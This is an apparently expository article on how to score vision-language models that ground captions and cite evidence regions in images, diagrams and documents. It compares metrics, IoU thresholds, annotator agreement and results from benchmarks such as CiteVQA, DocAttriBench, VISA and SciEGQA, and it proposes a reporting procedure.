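| Average precision at IoU 0.5 | Masks with annotated masks, regardless of their names | A good mask attached to the wrong phrase |
| Mean IoU | How closely masks overlap | Wrong phrases, and missed objects if the average covers only matched masks |
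| Mask recall | Masks and their phrases together | Extra masks and phrases for things that aren't there |

Mask recall is the only joint score among them. It pairs each predicted mask with at most one annotated mask and keeps the pairs with an IoU above 0.5. A language model, BERT, then compares the phrases attached to the two masks, and the pair counts if their similarity is also above 0.5. The score is the number of pairs that count divided by the number of annotated masks. This tests the text only loosely, since "a woman in a red coat" and "a woman in a black coat" would probably pass as similar.

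The measures can rank models in opposite orders. In the comparison by Rasheed and colleagues, BuboGPT had the highest METEOR score (17.1) but the lowest CIDEr score (3.5) and the lowest mask recall (27.0%), so a builder using only METEOR would have picked the model that recovered the fewest objects.

### GroundCap's combined metric and its human raters

*GroundCap* (Oliveira, Teodoro and Martins de Matos, 2025) merges the caption score and the grounding score into one number and checks the result against people's ratings. The dataset has 52,016 frames from 77 films, each with an automatically generated caption, and people corrected the captions for 344 of them. A segmentation model finds the objects and gives each one an identifier, such as person-0. Tags in the caption link phrases to these identifiers, so "a bald man" and a later mention of "the man" can both point to person-0. Actions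 are also tagged, so "frowns" points to the person who is frowning.

The combined metric, gMETEOR, is the harmonic mean of METEOR and an F1 score:

gMETEOR = 2 × METEOR × F1 / (METEOR + F1)

This F1 compares the identifiers in the caption with the detector's list of objects. It doesn't measure box overlap, and it treats the detector's labels as correct, so if the detector labels a cat as a dog, a caption about a dog gets full credit. It also doesn't check which words each identifier is attached to, so a caption that swapped the identifiers of the woman and the bakery would score the same.

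The formula also gives the two parts unequal influence. The model that Oliveira and colleagues fine-tuned had a METEOR score of 0.24 and an F1 of 0.70, which combine to 0.36. Raising F1 to 1.00 would only bring the result to 0.39, while raising METEOR by 0.10 would bring it to 0.46. METEOR scores are typically far below 1, so the combined score depends mostly on METEOR.

Three people then rated each caption from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

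- Grounding precision: whether the tags are of the right type, on the right words and linked to the right objects
- Grounding recall: whether the caption refers to all the detected objects
- Description accuracy: whether the actions, relationships and details are right
- Language quality: whether the caption is grammatical and reads naturally
- Overall quality

Corrected captions averaged 4.34 for overall quality, compared with 4.22 for the fine-tuned model's captions and 4.07 for the automatic ones. gMETEOR barely correlated with the ratings, at −0.07 for overall quality and −0.15 for description accuracy, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The F1 score alone did no better, with a correlation of 0.03 for overall quality.

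The raters agreed fairly well on some captions, so noisy ratings can't fully explain why the metric failed. Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) was 0.82 for the overall quality of the fine-tuned model's captions, but only 0.41 for the corrected ones. The narrow range of quality may be part of the reason for the metric's failure, because correlations are hard to detect when nearly every caption scores above 4. After Oliveira and colleagues put examples of human ratings in ChatGPT-4o's prompt, its ratings of overall quality had a correlation of 0.78 with the human ones. A model judge that has been checked against people seems a better choice than gMETEOR for judging whole captions, but it doesn't replace a joint score for each phrase.

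### Where overlap thresholds mislead

Suppose an annotator boxes a line of text that is 400 pixels wide and 20 high, and the model draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too low. The boxes share 400 × 10 = 4,000 pixels and cover 12,000 together, so their IoU is 0.33. The box fails the usual threshold of 0.5, though a reader would find the line at once. The same 10-pixel error on a sign 200 pixels on each side gives an IoU of 0.90.

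Human annotators' boxes also overlap less for small regions. In *ChildGaze*, two annotators' boxes had a mean IoU of 0.892 for children's faces but only 0.661 for their left hands. An IoU threshold of 0.5 is therefore stricter for small or thin regions.

*Chain of Evidence* relaxes the rule and accepts a box if its IoU is at least 0.3 or its centre falls inside the correct region. The misplaced text box passes. However, the centre test barely helps with thin lines, because a box that is 11 pixels too low has its centre outside the line. It mainly lets through boxes that are too big. A box around an entire page would pass whenever the evidence is in the middle of the page. *CiteVQA* (2026) avoids a hard cut-off by having a model grade each cited region from 0 to 5, with 3 or 4 for a slightly off-centre crop.

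Large boxes also do well on any measure of how much of the evidence they cover. A box around the whole photograph covers all the evidence but doesn't help the reader. IoU limits this only loosely. A box that encloses the evidence can reach 0.5 with twice the evidence's area, or 0.3 with 3.3 times its area. Some extra margin is harmless, and Strafforello and colleagues found that people prefer it to a box that cuts something off, so it makes sense to report box size as well as IoU.

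A claim may also have more than one correct region. The name ROSSI might be on the sign, the awning and the window, and any one of them would support the answer. If the annotator boxed only the sign, a model that cites the awning gets no credit. By contrast, the claim "the bakery is between a bank and a chemist" needs all three shops. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit note that most benchmarks for locating described objects assume one object per description, which is often unrealistic. An evaluation should record whether regions are alternatives, in which case it can score the best match, or parts of the same evidence, in which case it should require all of them.

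### When annotators disagree about the evidence

People agree closely on where a named thing is. In *MedSPOT* (2026), annotators boxed specified buttons and fields in clinical software, and their boxes had a mean IoU of 0.874, with every frame above 0.5. In *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark* (2022), five annotators outlined objects in kitchen videos, and their masks had a mean IoU of 90.3% for the objects that all of them outlined. For 13% of the listed objects, though, they disagreed about whether to draw an outline.

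Agreement is much lower when people have to decide which part of a page is the evidence. *ViDoRe V3* (2026), a benchmark for finding and using information in document pages, reports a mean IoU of 0.50 between annotators, ranging from 0.44 to 0.62 across its datasets. One person may box a single cell and another the whole table, and both can be right. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, many annotators' boxes would not count as a match for another annotator's.

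To see how much this affected model scores, *ViDoRe V3* also scored only the pages where annotators had a mean IoU of at least 0.7. The F1 score of Qwen3-VL-30B rose from 0.089 to 0.311, and that of Gemini 3 Pro from 0.065 to 0.208. So ambiguous evidence probably accounts for a good part of the low scores, although pages that people agree on may also be easier. Both models still scored well below humans on these pages.

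### Locating errors in captions

*GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, June 2026) tests whether models can find what is wrong with a caption. The model receives an image and a sentence that usually contains an error, and has to explain the error and box the part of the image that reveals it. The test set has 5,606 sentences for 2,569 images, and the errors come from captioning models and from image generators that didn't follow their instructions. Annotators wrote the reference explanations and drew the boxes, and GPT-5 graded the models' explanations against the references. The columns for boxes give the percentage that reached each IoU threshold.

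| Model | IoU 0.3 | IoU 0.5 | IoU 0.7 | Explanation, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34.1 | 17.4 | 6.5 | 70 |
| GPT-5 mini | 32.5 | 14.7 | 4.2 | 70 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 30.8 | 22.8 | 16.4 | 62 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.1 | 12.1 | 9.1 | 54 |
| Model fine-tuned on the training set | 42.6 | 30.2 | 18.4 | 58 |

Among the models without this training, which one leads depends on the IoU threshold. GPT-5 finds the rough area most often, while Qwen3-VL-30B draws tighter boxes. Training improved the boxes far more than the explanations. It more than doubled the base model's score at an IoU of 0.5, which had been 12.1%, but raised its explanation score by only 4 points from 54.

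Gao and colleagues also checked whether the models simply draw boxes of the wrong size. They divided the area of each predicted box by the area of the correct one. For most models the median ratio was close to 1, although GPT-5 mini tended to draw larger boxes. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the failures, and many boxes are in the wrong place. A box of exactly the right size still has to cover two-thirds of the correct region to reach an IoU of 0.5. Shrinking or enlarging every box by a fixed factor is unlikely to help much. (A median of 1 can still hide a wide spread, with some boxes far too big and others far too small.)

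The benchmark scores text and boxes separately. GPT-5's score of 70 for its explanations is an average grade, not the share that were correct, so we can't work out even a range for how often the model got both the text and the boxes right. GPT-5 also graded its own explanations, which may have raised its score.

### Locating the evidence in diagrams

*DRAGON* (Iyengar, Kumar and colleagues, April 2026) tests whether models can find all the evidence for an answer in a chart, map, circuit or other diagram. The model gets the diagram, the question and the correct answer, and has to box everything a person would need to verify the answer, including labels, legends and axes. The test set has 2,445 questions from six existing datasets, and people checked the evidence for them. In one example, the answer is 36, the difference between two lines in a chart that are at 64 and 28 in 1985. The evidence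 is those two data points, and none of the eight models located both precisely. Several boxed the title or a whole line instead.

Iyengar and colleagues used three measures. The first is the highest IoU between any predicted box and any correct box, which shows whether the model found at least one piece of evidence. The second, grounding IoU, merges all the predicted boxes into one area and all the correct boxes into another, then compares the two. The third, F1, counts how many individual boxes match.

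Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result, on questions about maps from the MapIQ dataset. Its best single box had a mean IoU of 53.7%, but its grounding IoU was 28.4% and its F1 was 21.8%. The best F1 was 9.5% on charts, 5.7% on circuits and 4.0% on infographics. With one prompt, Opus 4.6 had at least one box with an IoU above 0.3 for 96.2% of the MapIQ questions, so an evaluation that accepts any one good box would make it look nearly perfect. Its merged boxes passed that threshold for only 44.2% of the questions.

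That prompt instructed the model to check its first set of boxes and add more if in doubt, but never to remove any. Compared with asking once, this raised the IoU of the best box on MapIQ from 51.1% to 58.4%, while grounding IoU fell from 31.0% to 30.0%. Extra boxes give a model more chances at one good match, so a score based on the best match should include a limit on the number of boxes or a penalty for unnecessary ones.

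Some of the low scores may come from coordinate formats, because the prompts asked every model for pixel coordinates, even models that normally use another format. Newer models, including later versions of Claude Opus, would probably score higher.

The reference evidence is partly a matter of judgement. When annotators chose from the same candidate regions, they agreed on whether the evidence was complete for 87% of chart questions and 73% of circuit questions. Iyengar and colleagues acknowledge that different sets of regions can be equally valid and that boxes fit wires and curved arrows poorly.

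Every model in this experiment received the correct answer, so the results show that models are poor at finding the evidence for an answer they already have. The experiment can't establish the paper's conclusion that models often answer correctly without identifying the evidence. A joint score would require the model to produce both the answer and the evidence.

### Choosing thresholds and reporting the scores

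This procedure works for captions, answers and reports:

1. Choose the unit. Score each answer if it makes a single claim, and each phrase or claim in a longer text. Write down what counts as correct text before looking at any model's output.
2. Have two people mark the regions for a sample of at least 100 items. They should mark alternatives and parts separately, and label items that have no region, such as "there is no dog".
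3. Calculate the agreement between the two people for each type of region, such as text lines, objects and charts. If it is low, first check whether they disagree about what the evidence is or only about where its edges are. Clearer instructions can help with the evidence, and a lower threshold with the edges.
4. Show readers boxes with different amounts of error and ask them to find the evidence. For each type of region, use the lowest IoU at which nearly all of them succeed. Fix these thresholds before testing the models.
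5. Score one person's boxes against the other's at those thresholds. If only 70% pass, a model with a region score of 68% has little measurable room to improve.
6. Count missing and unreadable boxes as wrong. Score items without a region separately, and give credit there for drawing no box.
7. Run a baseline that always boxes the whole image. If it scores well, the measure is too lenient towards large boxes.
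8. Report the text score, the region score and the joint score, along with the four counts behind them. Repeat the region and joint scores at IoU 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and add the number of boxes per item and the median ratio of predicted to correct area.

For the model that got 80 answers and 60 regions right, the report might look like this:

| | Region right | Region wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
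| Answer right | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Answer wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The joint score is 45%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 55%, so 100 items are too few to tell two similar models apart. The 35 correct answers with a wrong region will waste a reader's time or make them doubt a true answer. The 15 wrong answers with the right region are less dangerous than the 5 with a wrong region, because a reader who looks at the box may notice the mistake.

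## Citing regions in documents and screenshots

To cite its evidence in a long document, a model has to find the right page, answer the question, and mark the paragraph, table or figure that supports the answer. It can get the answer right and still fail at the other two steps. In one example from *CiteVQA*, a benchmark published in May 2026, the user asks what a technical lead and a programmer would cost per hour in each optional extra year of a contract. GPT-5.4 gives all ten rates correctly, starting at $170 for the technical lead. But it boxes a different price table in the same contract, where that rate is $145, so a reader who checks the box would conclude that the answer is wrong.

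Finding the right pages improves a model's answers more than locating the evidence within them. In *SciEGQA*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,623 questions about 80 scientific papers and gave models the whole paper, only the pages with the evidence, or only the evidence itself. In a later version with 2026 models, GPT-5.2 answered 65.4% of questions correctly with the whole paper, 81.4% with the evidence pages and 85.2% with only the evidence. Qwen3.5-27B scored 43.0%, 69.7% and 77.0%.

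Models also cite irrelevant pages. In *AttriSwarm*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) added between 2 and 32 such pages to questions from *CiteVQA*. As the number grew, a small Qwen3-VL model cited more of the irrelevant pages and gave fewer correct answers.

### Why boxes from a layout parser are easier to score

A layout parser divides a page into elements, such as paragraphs, tables and figures, and gives each one a box. If the reference evidence consists of these elements, annotators only have to choose from a list. Annotators who draw boxes freely also have to decide where each one starts and ends, which is one reason those of *ViDoRe V3* agreed poorly. MinerU, the parser used for *CiteVQA*, produces nearly the same boundaries each time it processes a file.

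This makes scoring consistent, but it also fixes how large a region a model has to mark. Suppose the answer is in a 40-pixel-high row of a 400-pixel-high table. A box around the row has an IoU of 0.10 with the table, so it counts as a miss, although many readers would find it more helpful than a box around the whole table. The *CiteVQA* prompt therefore tells models to cite whole elements and never a single row.

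Benchmarks also differ in what they count as part of an element. *CiteVQA* requires separate boxes for captions and footnotes, while *SciEGQA* includes a table's title and notes in the table's region. This hardly matters for a large table, but if a table is 60 pixels high and its title and notes add 70 pixels at the same width, the two boxes have an IoU of 60/130, or 0.46. A model trained on one convention would fail on such a table under the other at the usual threshold of 0.5.

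People can draw consistent boxes if the rules are strict enough. For *SciEGQA*, annotators marked the smallest self-contained regions before anyone wrote questions. Two people marked each paper, and a third reviewed any pair of boxes with an IoU below 0.9. This took a lot of work for 80 papers, which explains the appeal of parsers for larger datasets.

### VISA: screenshots in, an answer and a box out

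*VISA* (December 2024) set the pattern for later systems. The model receives a question and up to three screenshots of documents. It writes an answer, the number of the relevant document and the corners of a box, all as text. Because it works from screenshots, it needs no access to the document's underlying text. The researchers fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2-VL on data they built from existing collections:

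- Wiki-VISA has 87,000 training questions and 3,000 test questions about Wikipedia pages. People had already marked the passage, table or list that contained each answer, so the researchers only had to render the page and record where that element appeared.
- Paper-VISA has 100,000 training questions and 2,160 test questions about pages of biomedical papers. The researchers drew a box around one element and had Qwen2-VL-72B write a question and answer about its contents.
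- FineWeb-VISA has 60,000 web pages labelled in a similar way, for training only.

The table gives the percentage of correct boxes and answers.

| Model and input | Wiki-VISA boxes | Wiki-VISA answers | Paper-VISA boxes | Paper-VISA answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B without fine-tuning | 1.5 | 60.4 | 1.5 | 43.1 |
| *VISA*, 7B, right document only | 54.2 | 65.2 | 68.2 | 43.8 |
| *VISA*, 7B, right document and two others | 37.7 | 41.8 | 59.9 | 39.2 |

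Fine-tuning mostly improved how well the models located evidence. The fine-tuned 7B model answered only slightly better than a model ten times its size, but its boxes went from almost never right to right more than half the time. With two extra documents, its score fell by 16.5 points on Wiki-VISA boxes and 23.4 points on answers.

The models also boxed fewer passages correctly when the passages were further down a long page. On Wikipedia screenshots, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 75.6% for passages on the first page to 50.1% for those further down, and the 2B model's fell from 70.0% to 18.7%.

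The models did not transfer well between datasets. The model trained on Paper-VISA got 0.2% of boxes right on Wiki-VISA, and the one trained on Wiki-VISA got 27.8% right on Paper-VISA. The second result depended on randomly cropping the training screenshots, which varied their size. Without cropping, that model's score on Paper-VISA fell to 1.7%, although its score on Wiki-VISA rose to 58.8%. A builder who tests only on pages like the training pages would therefore pick the version without cropping and miss its poor performance on other pages.

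Boxes did not improve *VISA*'s answers. A version trained to answer without boxes got 67.6% right on Wiki-VISA, compared with 65.2% for the version with boxes. *VISA* writes the box after the answer, so the box could not directly help.

The researchers also examined 50 errors on Wiki-VISA. In 43, the model boxed the wrong part of the document. In 4, the box was in roughly the right place but misaligned, and in 3, the model marked a smaller or larger unit than the reference, such as one cell of a table.

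### Labelling evidence by hiding it

Most document question-answering datasets don't mark where on the page the answer is. *DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) uses MAPPET to add these locations to existing datasets automatically. It also relabels parts of the *VISA* data, because Paper-VISA contained wrong bounding boxes and questions that mentioned the box itself.

MAPPET hides each element of a page in turn and measures how much less likely the known answer becomes. It uses perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

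perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the answer and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i. If the model were certain of every token, the perplexity would be 1. The score of an element is the rise in log perplexity when that element is hidden:

score = log(perplexity with the element hidden) − log(perplexity with the full page)

Suppose the answer has a perplexity of 1.5 with the full page. If hiding a table raises it to 6.0, the table's score is ln(6.0 / 1.5), or 1.39. If hiding a paragraph raises it only to 1.6, the paragraph's score is ln(1.6 / 1.5), or 0.06.

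The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Docling, a layout parser, finds the elements on the page.
2. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rewrites short answers as full sentences.
3. The same model calculates a score for every element.
4. The element with the highest score becomes the evidence.
5. A filter discards the question if the highest score is below 0.1, or if it is less than 0.1 above the second highest.

In the example, the table would become the evidence. If the paragraph had the highest score on its page, the filter would discard the question.

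The score is an average over tokens, so adding tokens that don't depend on the evidence lowers it. Suppose only one token, a number from the table, depends on the evidence, and hiding the table cuts that token's probability from 0.9 to 0.3. Its log probability falls by ln 3, or about 1.10. A 10-token answer then scores 0.11, and the question is kept. A 20-token answer scores 0.055, so the question is dropped even though the table is just as important.

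The result is *DocAttriBench*, published in September 2026, with 295,554 questions about 237,418 page images. To check the labels, three annotators marked the evidence for 100 questions from each source. On scanned business documents from the DocVQA collection, 98.9% of the labels that passed the filter matched one of the annotators' boxes. That fell to 88.0% when De Grandis and colleagues also counted a label as wrong if the original answer was wrong. MAPPET finds the region that makes a given answer likely, so it can label a region as evidence for a wrong answer.

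De Grandis and colleagues also ran a control that hid an equal area elsewhere on the page. The numbers are average changes in the log probability of each answer token.

| Part of the page hidden | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The labelled evidence | −0.914 | −0.714 |
| A random region of the same size | −0.232 | −0.178 |
| Everything except the evidence | +0.061 | +0.107 |

The Qwen2.5 column is partly circular, because that model was used to select regions that had this effect. The InternVL2.5 column is better evidence, because that model was not used for the labelling. It also lost far more from hiding the labelled region than from hiding a random one, and the labelled region alone was enough to keep the answer likely.

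*CiteVQA* uses a stricter rule. An AI agent first collects the elements needed to answer a question, 2.57 on average, sometimes from several pages or documents. The pipeline then hides each element in turn and has a strong model answer the question. An element counts as crucial evidence if the model no longer gets the right answer when it is hidden. The pipeline drops any question that has no crucial element.

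The two rules give different results when an answer depends on more than one region. For example, a model might need revenue from one table and profit from another to calculate a profit margin. *CiteVQA* would label both tables as crucial, because the model couldn't answer correctly if either were removed. MAPPET would pick one table, or discard the question if the two scores were close.

### What a masking label says about the document

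A label made this way shows that the labelling model needed the element when everything else was still visible. It does not establish whether the element contains the answer, which is a fact about the document.

Suppose a report shows a number in a chart and repeats it in a sentence. A labelling model that reads charts well can still answer when either one is hidden, so neither counts as crucial evidence. A weaker model that can't read the chart fails when the sentence is hidden, so the sentence becomes the only crucial evidence. The labels therefore depend on the model as well as the document. A model may also be able to answer from its training data, without the page. *CiteVQA* guards against this by removing questions that Qwen3-VL-235B can answer without any document.

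Documents often state the same fact in more than one place. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a survey report in which 92% of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The figure appears in a chart and in the text on both page 7 and page 34, but the benchmark accepts only the first chart as evidence. In their test sample from MMLongBench-Doc, a collection of questions about long PDFs, 19.5% of questions relied on a fact that also appeared outside the accepted location. Across their two samples from that collection, the share was 54% for financial reports and 4% for tutorial slides. An AI model made these annotations, and a check by two people suggested that it had missed some repeats and that the corrected rate was 30–33%.

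Filtering by masking tends to remove such questions, so *DocAttriBench* contains fewer of them than real documents would produce. A system for financial reports could do well on *DocAttriBench* and still face a situation that the benchmark rarely covers. A better test for such a system would list every place that states each fact and accept any of them. Yuan and colleagues also found that the accepted pages were wrong for 5.5% of the MMLongBench-Doc questions, for example because an annotator had used the printed page number instead of the page's position in the file.

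### CiteVQA and Strict Attributed Accuracy

*CiteVQA* has 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs in English and Chinese, which average 40.6 pages. Some questions come with a single document and others with several. The model has to answer and give a page number and box for each piece of evidence. Three scores feed into the main one:

- Answer: a grade from 0 to 5 from a model that compares the answer with the reference answer.
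- Relevance: a grade from 0 to 5 from the same judge, for how well the cited regions support the answer.
- Recall: the share of crucial elements that some cited box matches with an IoU of at least 0.5.

Strict Attributed Accuracy (SAA) gives a question 1 point if the answer grade is at least 4 and either the relevance grade is at least 4 or recall is at least 0.6. Otherwise the question gets 0. The table shows results out of 100 for 7 of the 20 models tested. "Right page" is the share of pages with crucial evidence that the model cited.

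| Model | Answer | Right page | Recall | SAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 86.1 | 87.9 | 66.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 84.5 | 91.8 | 45.4 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 83.4 | 31.0 | 59.0 |
| Seed2.0-Pro | 81.3 | 64.4 | 28.5 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (best open model) | 72.3 | 57.8 | 11.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 49.9 | 7.7 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2 | 31.1 | 1.0 | 7.5 |

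A joint score can be higher than recall, even though it also requires a correct answer, for two reasons. First, SAA rounds up, so a model that finds three of five crucial elements has a recall of 0.6 but can earn the full point. Second, the relevance grade can earn the point at any recall. In one example, the question is how much an energy gap widens, and the answer is 0.40 − 0.14 = 0.26 electronvolts. Gemini-2.5-Pro answered correctly but matched only half of the crucial evidence. The judge gave its citations a 4 for relevance, so the model got the point.

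The relevance grade fixes a real problem by letting a model cite a second place that states the same fact. But it also makes SAA depend on the judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, which was one of the models under test. On 200 samples, the judge's average grades were within 0.16 points of those from human experts. However, SAA depends on whether each individual grade reaches 4, and similar averages don't guarantee agreement on that.

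Qwen3.6-Plus has an answer score of 85.9 but an SAA of 17.5. The difference isn't the share of correct answers with bad citations, because the answer score is an average grade, and an answer graded 3 out of 5 adds to it without counting as correct under SAA.

Imprecise boxes explain few of the failures. The researchers sorted each model's failures by cause, and between 1.0% and 5.0% had the right element but an inaccurate box. Between 34.8% and 51.7% were correct answers that cited the wrong page or element, or gave no box. The researchers call these cases attribution hallucination.

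The table's comparison of closed and open models is not entirely fair. Gemini models received the original PDFs and GPT-5.4 received full-resolution pages, but most open models received pages shrunk to at most 1,024 pixels on each side. Halving the number of pixels for Qwen3-VL-235B lowered its answer score from 72.3 to 66.8 and its SAA from 22.5 to 11.8. For region citations from small print, it makes sense to try larger images before switching models.

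The prompt may have caused errors too. It specifies boxes as left, top, right and bottom in thousandths of the page, which is the usual format for recent Qwen models. But in its worked example, what seems to be the one-line title of a table has a box 14 units wide and 306 units high, which fits a line of text only if the horizontal and vertical coordinates are swapped. A model that followed the example's coordinate order would put its boxes in the wrong place. Scoring the same output with the coordinates in both orders would show whether this happened.

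All of these models predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4. Claude Opus has since become much better at drawing boxes around objects, so current models may well do better on documents too.

### Training on masking labels

*DocAttriBench* uses single pages, so it tests whether a model can mark the evidence when given the right page. De Grandis and colleagues tested 16 open models with at most 38 billion parameters, and fine-tuned three of their own on the new labels. In the table, the box score is an F1 at an IoU of 0.5, and the joint score requires both the answer and the box to pass. The numbers are simple averages over the seven test sources, and for some models they differ by about a point from the paper's averages.

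| Model | Answer | Box | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.0 | 40.4 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.6 | 14.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 58.5 | 65.6 | 37.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.2 | 8.9 | 6.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, fine-tuned | 56.1 | 63.9 | 33.4 |
| *VISA*, 7B | 54.5 | 47.7 | 23.7 |

As in *VISA*, fine-tuning greatly improved the boxes and left answer quality roughly unchanged. It took about a day on two A100 processors, and the resulting 8B models beat a model four times their size. InternVL3.5 improved too, which shows that the labels are useful outside the Qwen family, which produced them. Some of the improvement probably comes from learning which units Docling treats as elements, since the training and test labels share that convention. Fine-tuning also helped on sources that were only in the test set, though the fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B had a box score of only 36.8 on web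 pages from one of them.

Qwen3-VL-32B's joint score is almost exactly the product of its other two scores (0.640 × 0.404 = 0.259), so its boxes were about as likely to be right when the answer was wrong as when it was right. A correct box from this model is therefore weak evidence that its answer is correct.

Supplying the correct answer didn't help much either. When Qwen3-VL-32B only had to locate the evidence, it scored 44.2 with the question alone and 46.8 with the question and answer.

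### Quoting the evidence instead of writing coordinates

A model that boxes the wrong paragraph may have found the right one and failed to express where it is. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, tested this in July 2026. Their method works as follows:

1. The model answers the question and copies out the passages that support the answer. For a table or figure, it can quote a cell, caption or note.
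2. A layout parser divides every page of the document into elements.
3. A second model turns each quote and each image of an element into a list of numbers, so that a quote and its source get similar lists.
4. A matching algorithm assigns each quote to a different element so that total similarity is as high as possible. The boxes of those elements become the citations.

They compared this with the normal *CiteVQA* prompt on 719 single-document questions, using six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Recall was at most 8.1% with coordinates and between 25.9% and 46.9% with quotes. Among correct answers, the share with inadequate citations under the SAA rule fell from 82–97% to 39–65%. Answer grades changed little, except for Qwen3-VL-8B, which lost 6.2 points.

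A parser and a search step could improve recall by themselves, so Liu and colleagues ran several controls. The table shows recall in percent for three of the models.

| Method | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 0.3 | 7.8 | 0.3 |
| Coordinates, moved to the best-matching element on the cited page | 9.8 | 22.9 | 6.5 |
| Search using only the question | 27.1 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
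| Search using the question and the model's answer | 38.4 | 40.5 | 41.8 |
| Search using the model's quotes | 39.9 | 44.5 | 29.9 |

Moving the boxes to whole elements helps, but not enough. Surprisingly, searching with only the question and the answer works nearly as well as searching with the quotes for two of these models, and better for the third. Liu and colleagues argue that the answer already contains information about where the evidence is. A simpler reading is that evidence tends to share words with the answer, so a search engine can find it whether or not the model used it. A region found this way may well support the answer, but it doesn't show whether the model relied on that region.

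The results show that a bad box is poor evidence that a model failed to find the right passage. Coordinates aren't a bad format for every model, since Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview does well with them. The coordinate condition followed the *CiteVQA* prompt, so if the odd example in that prompt misled models, it made quotes look better by comparison.

The method's parser produced a matching element for only 88.2% of the crucial evidence, which caps recall. A figure without a caption has nothing to quote. The matching step also assigns every quote to an element, even a quote the model invented, so a builder should reject matches with low similarity. Preparing a typical document takes about half a minute after the layout parse, but only once per document.

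Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B to quote better without any labelled regions. A judge model graded each answer and the retrieved regions, and reinforcement learning used this reward:

reward = (answer / 5) × (relevance + coverage) / 10

Each grade is from 0 to 5. A perfect answer with a relevance of 4 and a coverage of 3 scores 0.7, and a completely wrong answer scores 0 however good its evidence is. SAA rose from 22.4 to 33.8 and recall from 39.9% to 51.3%, but the model now cited 4.6 regions per answer instead of 2.1, and precision fell from 37.6% to 26.5%. Cutting the number of citations back to the old level eliminated the improvement in recall. A separate judge rated the larger sets of citations as more relevant, so at least some of the added citations were relevant, but readers have about twice as many boxes to check.

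### Checking one page at a time

In *AttriSwarm* (November 2026), Zhao and colleagues dealt with irrelevant pages by splitting up the work. A lead model breaks the question into smaller ones, and a search tool finds candidate pages for each. Separate copies of a model then check one page each for relevance and box the evidence on relevant pages. The lead model receives only those pages and their boxes, and writes the answer.

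On questions about slides, this raised Qwen3-VL-8B's answer accuracy from 57.1% to 68.4%, compared with the best result from giving it all the pages at once. A combined score for pages and boxes rose from 6.5 to 45.9. (This score multiplies the F1 for pages by the IoU for regions and ignores the answer, so it isn't comparable with SAA.)

The models in *AttriSwarm* had special training, unlike the baseline. Within the same design, training alone raised answer accuracy by an average of 18.9 points and region IoU by 23.0 across three models and three datasets. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the training rather than from splitting the work. Splitting the work has another advantage for a builder, since the lead model sees the boxes before it answers and they can influence the answer.

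### Answering from the cited region alone

IoU measures how closely a box matches the reference, but a reader needs to know whether the box contains enough to confirm the answer. *SciEGQA* tests this more directly. A model receives the correct pages and draws boxes around the evidence. The test crops those regions and gives them to Qwen3.5-27B, which must answer from them alone. The answering model is always the same, so differences in accuracy come from the boxes.

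| Source of the regions | Mean IoU (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | – | 77.0 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, fine-tuned | 37.2 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 36.0 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.9 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31.6 | 41.2 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 19.9 | 35.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.4 | 32.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.9 | 19.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 7.2 | 7.5 |

The two measures mostly agree. But Qwen3.5-397B has the highest IoU and only the third-highest accuracy, and GLM-4.6V-Flash has a lower IoU than Qwen3-VL-8B, yet its regions led to more correct answers. The low score for Kimi-K2.5 shows that Qwen3.5-27B could rarely guess the answers without useful evidence.

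The test has a serious loophole, though. A model that boxed the entire page would beat every model in the table, because Qwen3.5-27B got 69.7% right with the whole evidence page as input. Anyone who uses this test should report box size alongside accuracy, or limit how much of the page the boxes can cover.

With that limit in place, the method suits a builder who has questions and answers but no labelled regions. It measures support, because the region has to contain what is needed to answer the question, but not reliance, because a different model gives the answer.

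### Choosing what a document assistant returns

An assistant that cites documents can return a page number, a quote or a bounding box. Some of these are more useful to a reader than others, but a builder can convert one into another.

| What the assistant returns | What is left for the reader | How to turn it into a region |
|---|---|---|
| Page number | Search the page | Send the page and question to a model that writes boxes |
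| Quote | Find the quote and check that it is accurate | Match it to an element from a layout parser |
| Number of a parser element | Look at the element | Look up its box |
| Coordinates | Look at the box | Convert units and scale to the original page |

The third option is to use the numbered-region format for documents, as is done for photographs. Liu and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. The format would avoid coordinate errors and failed matches, though the model could still choose the wrong element.

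Converting a page number or quote into a region happens after the answer is final, so the product shouldn't present the region as where the model got its information.

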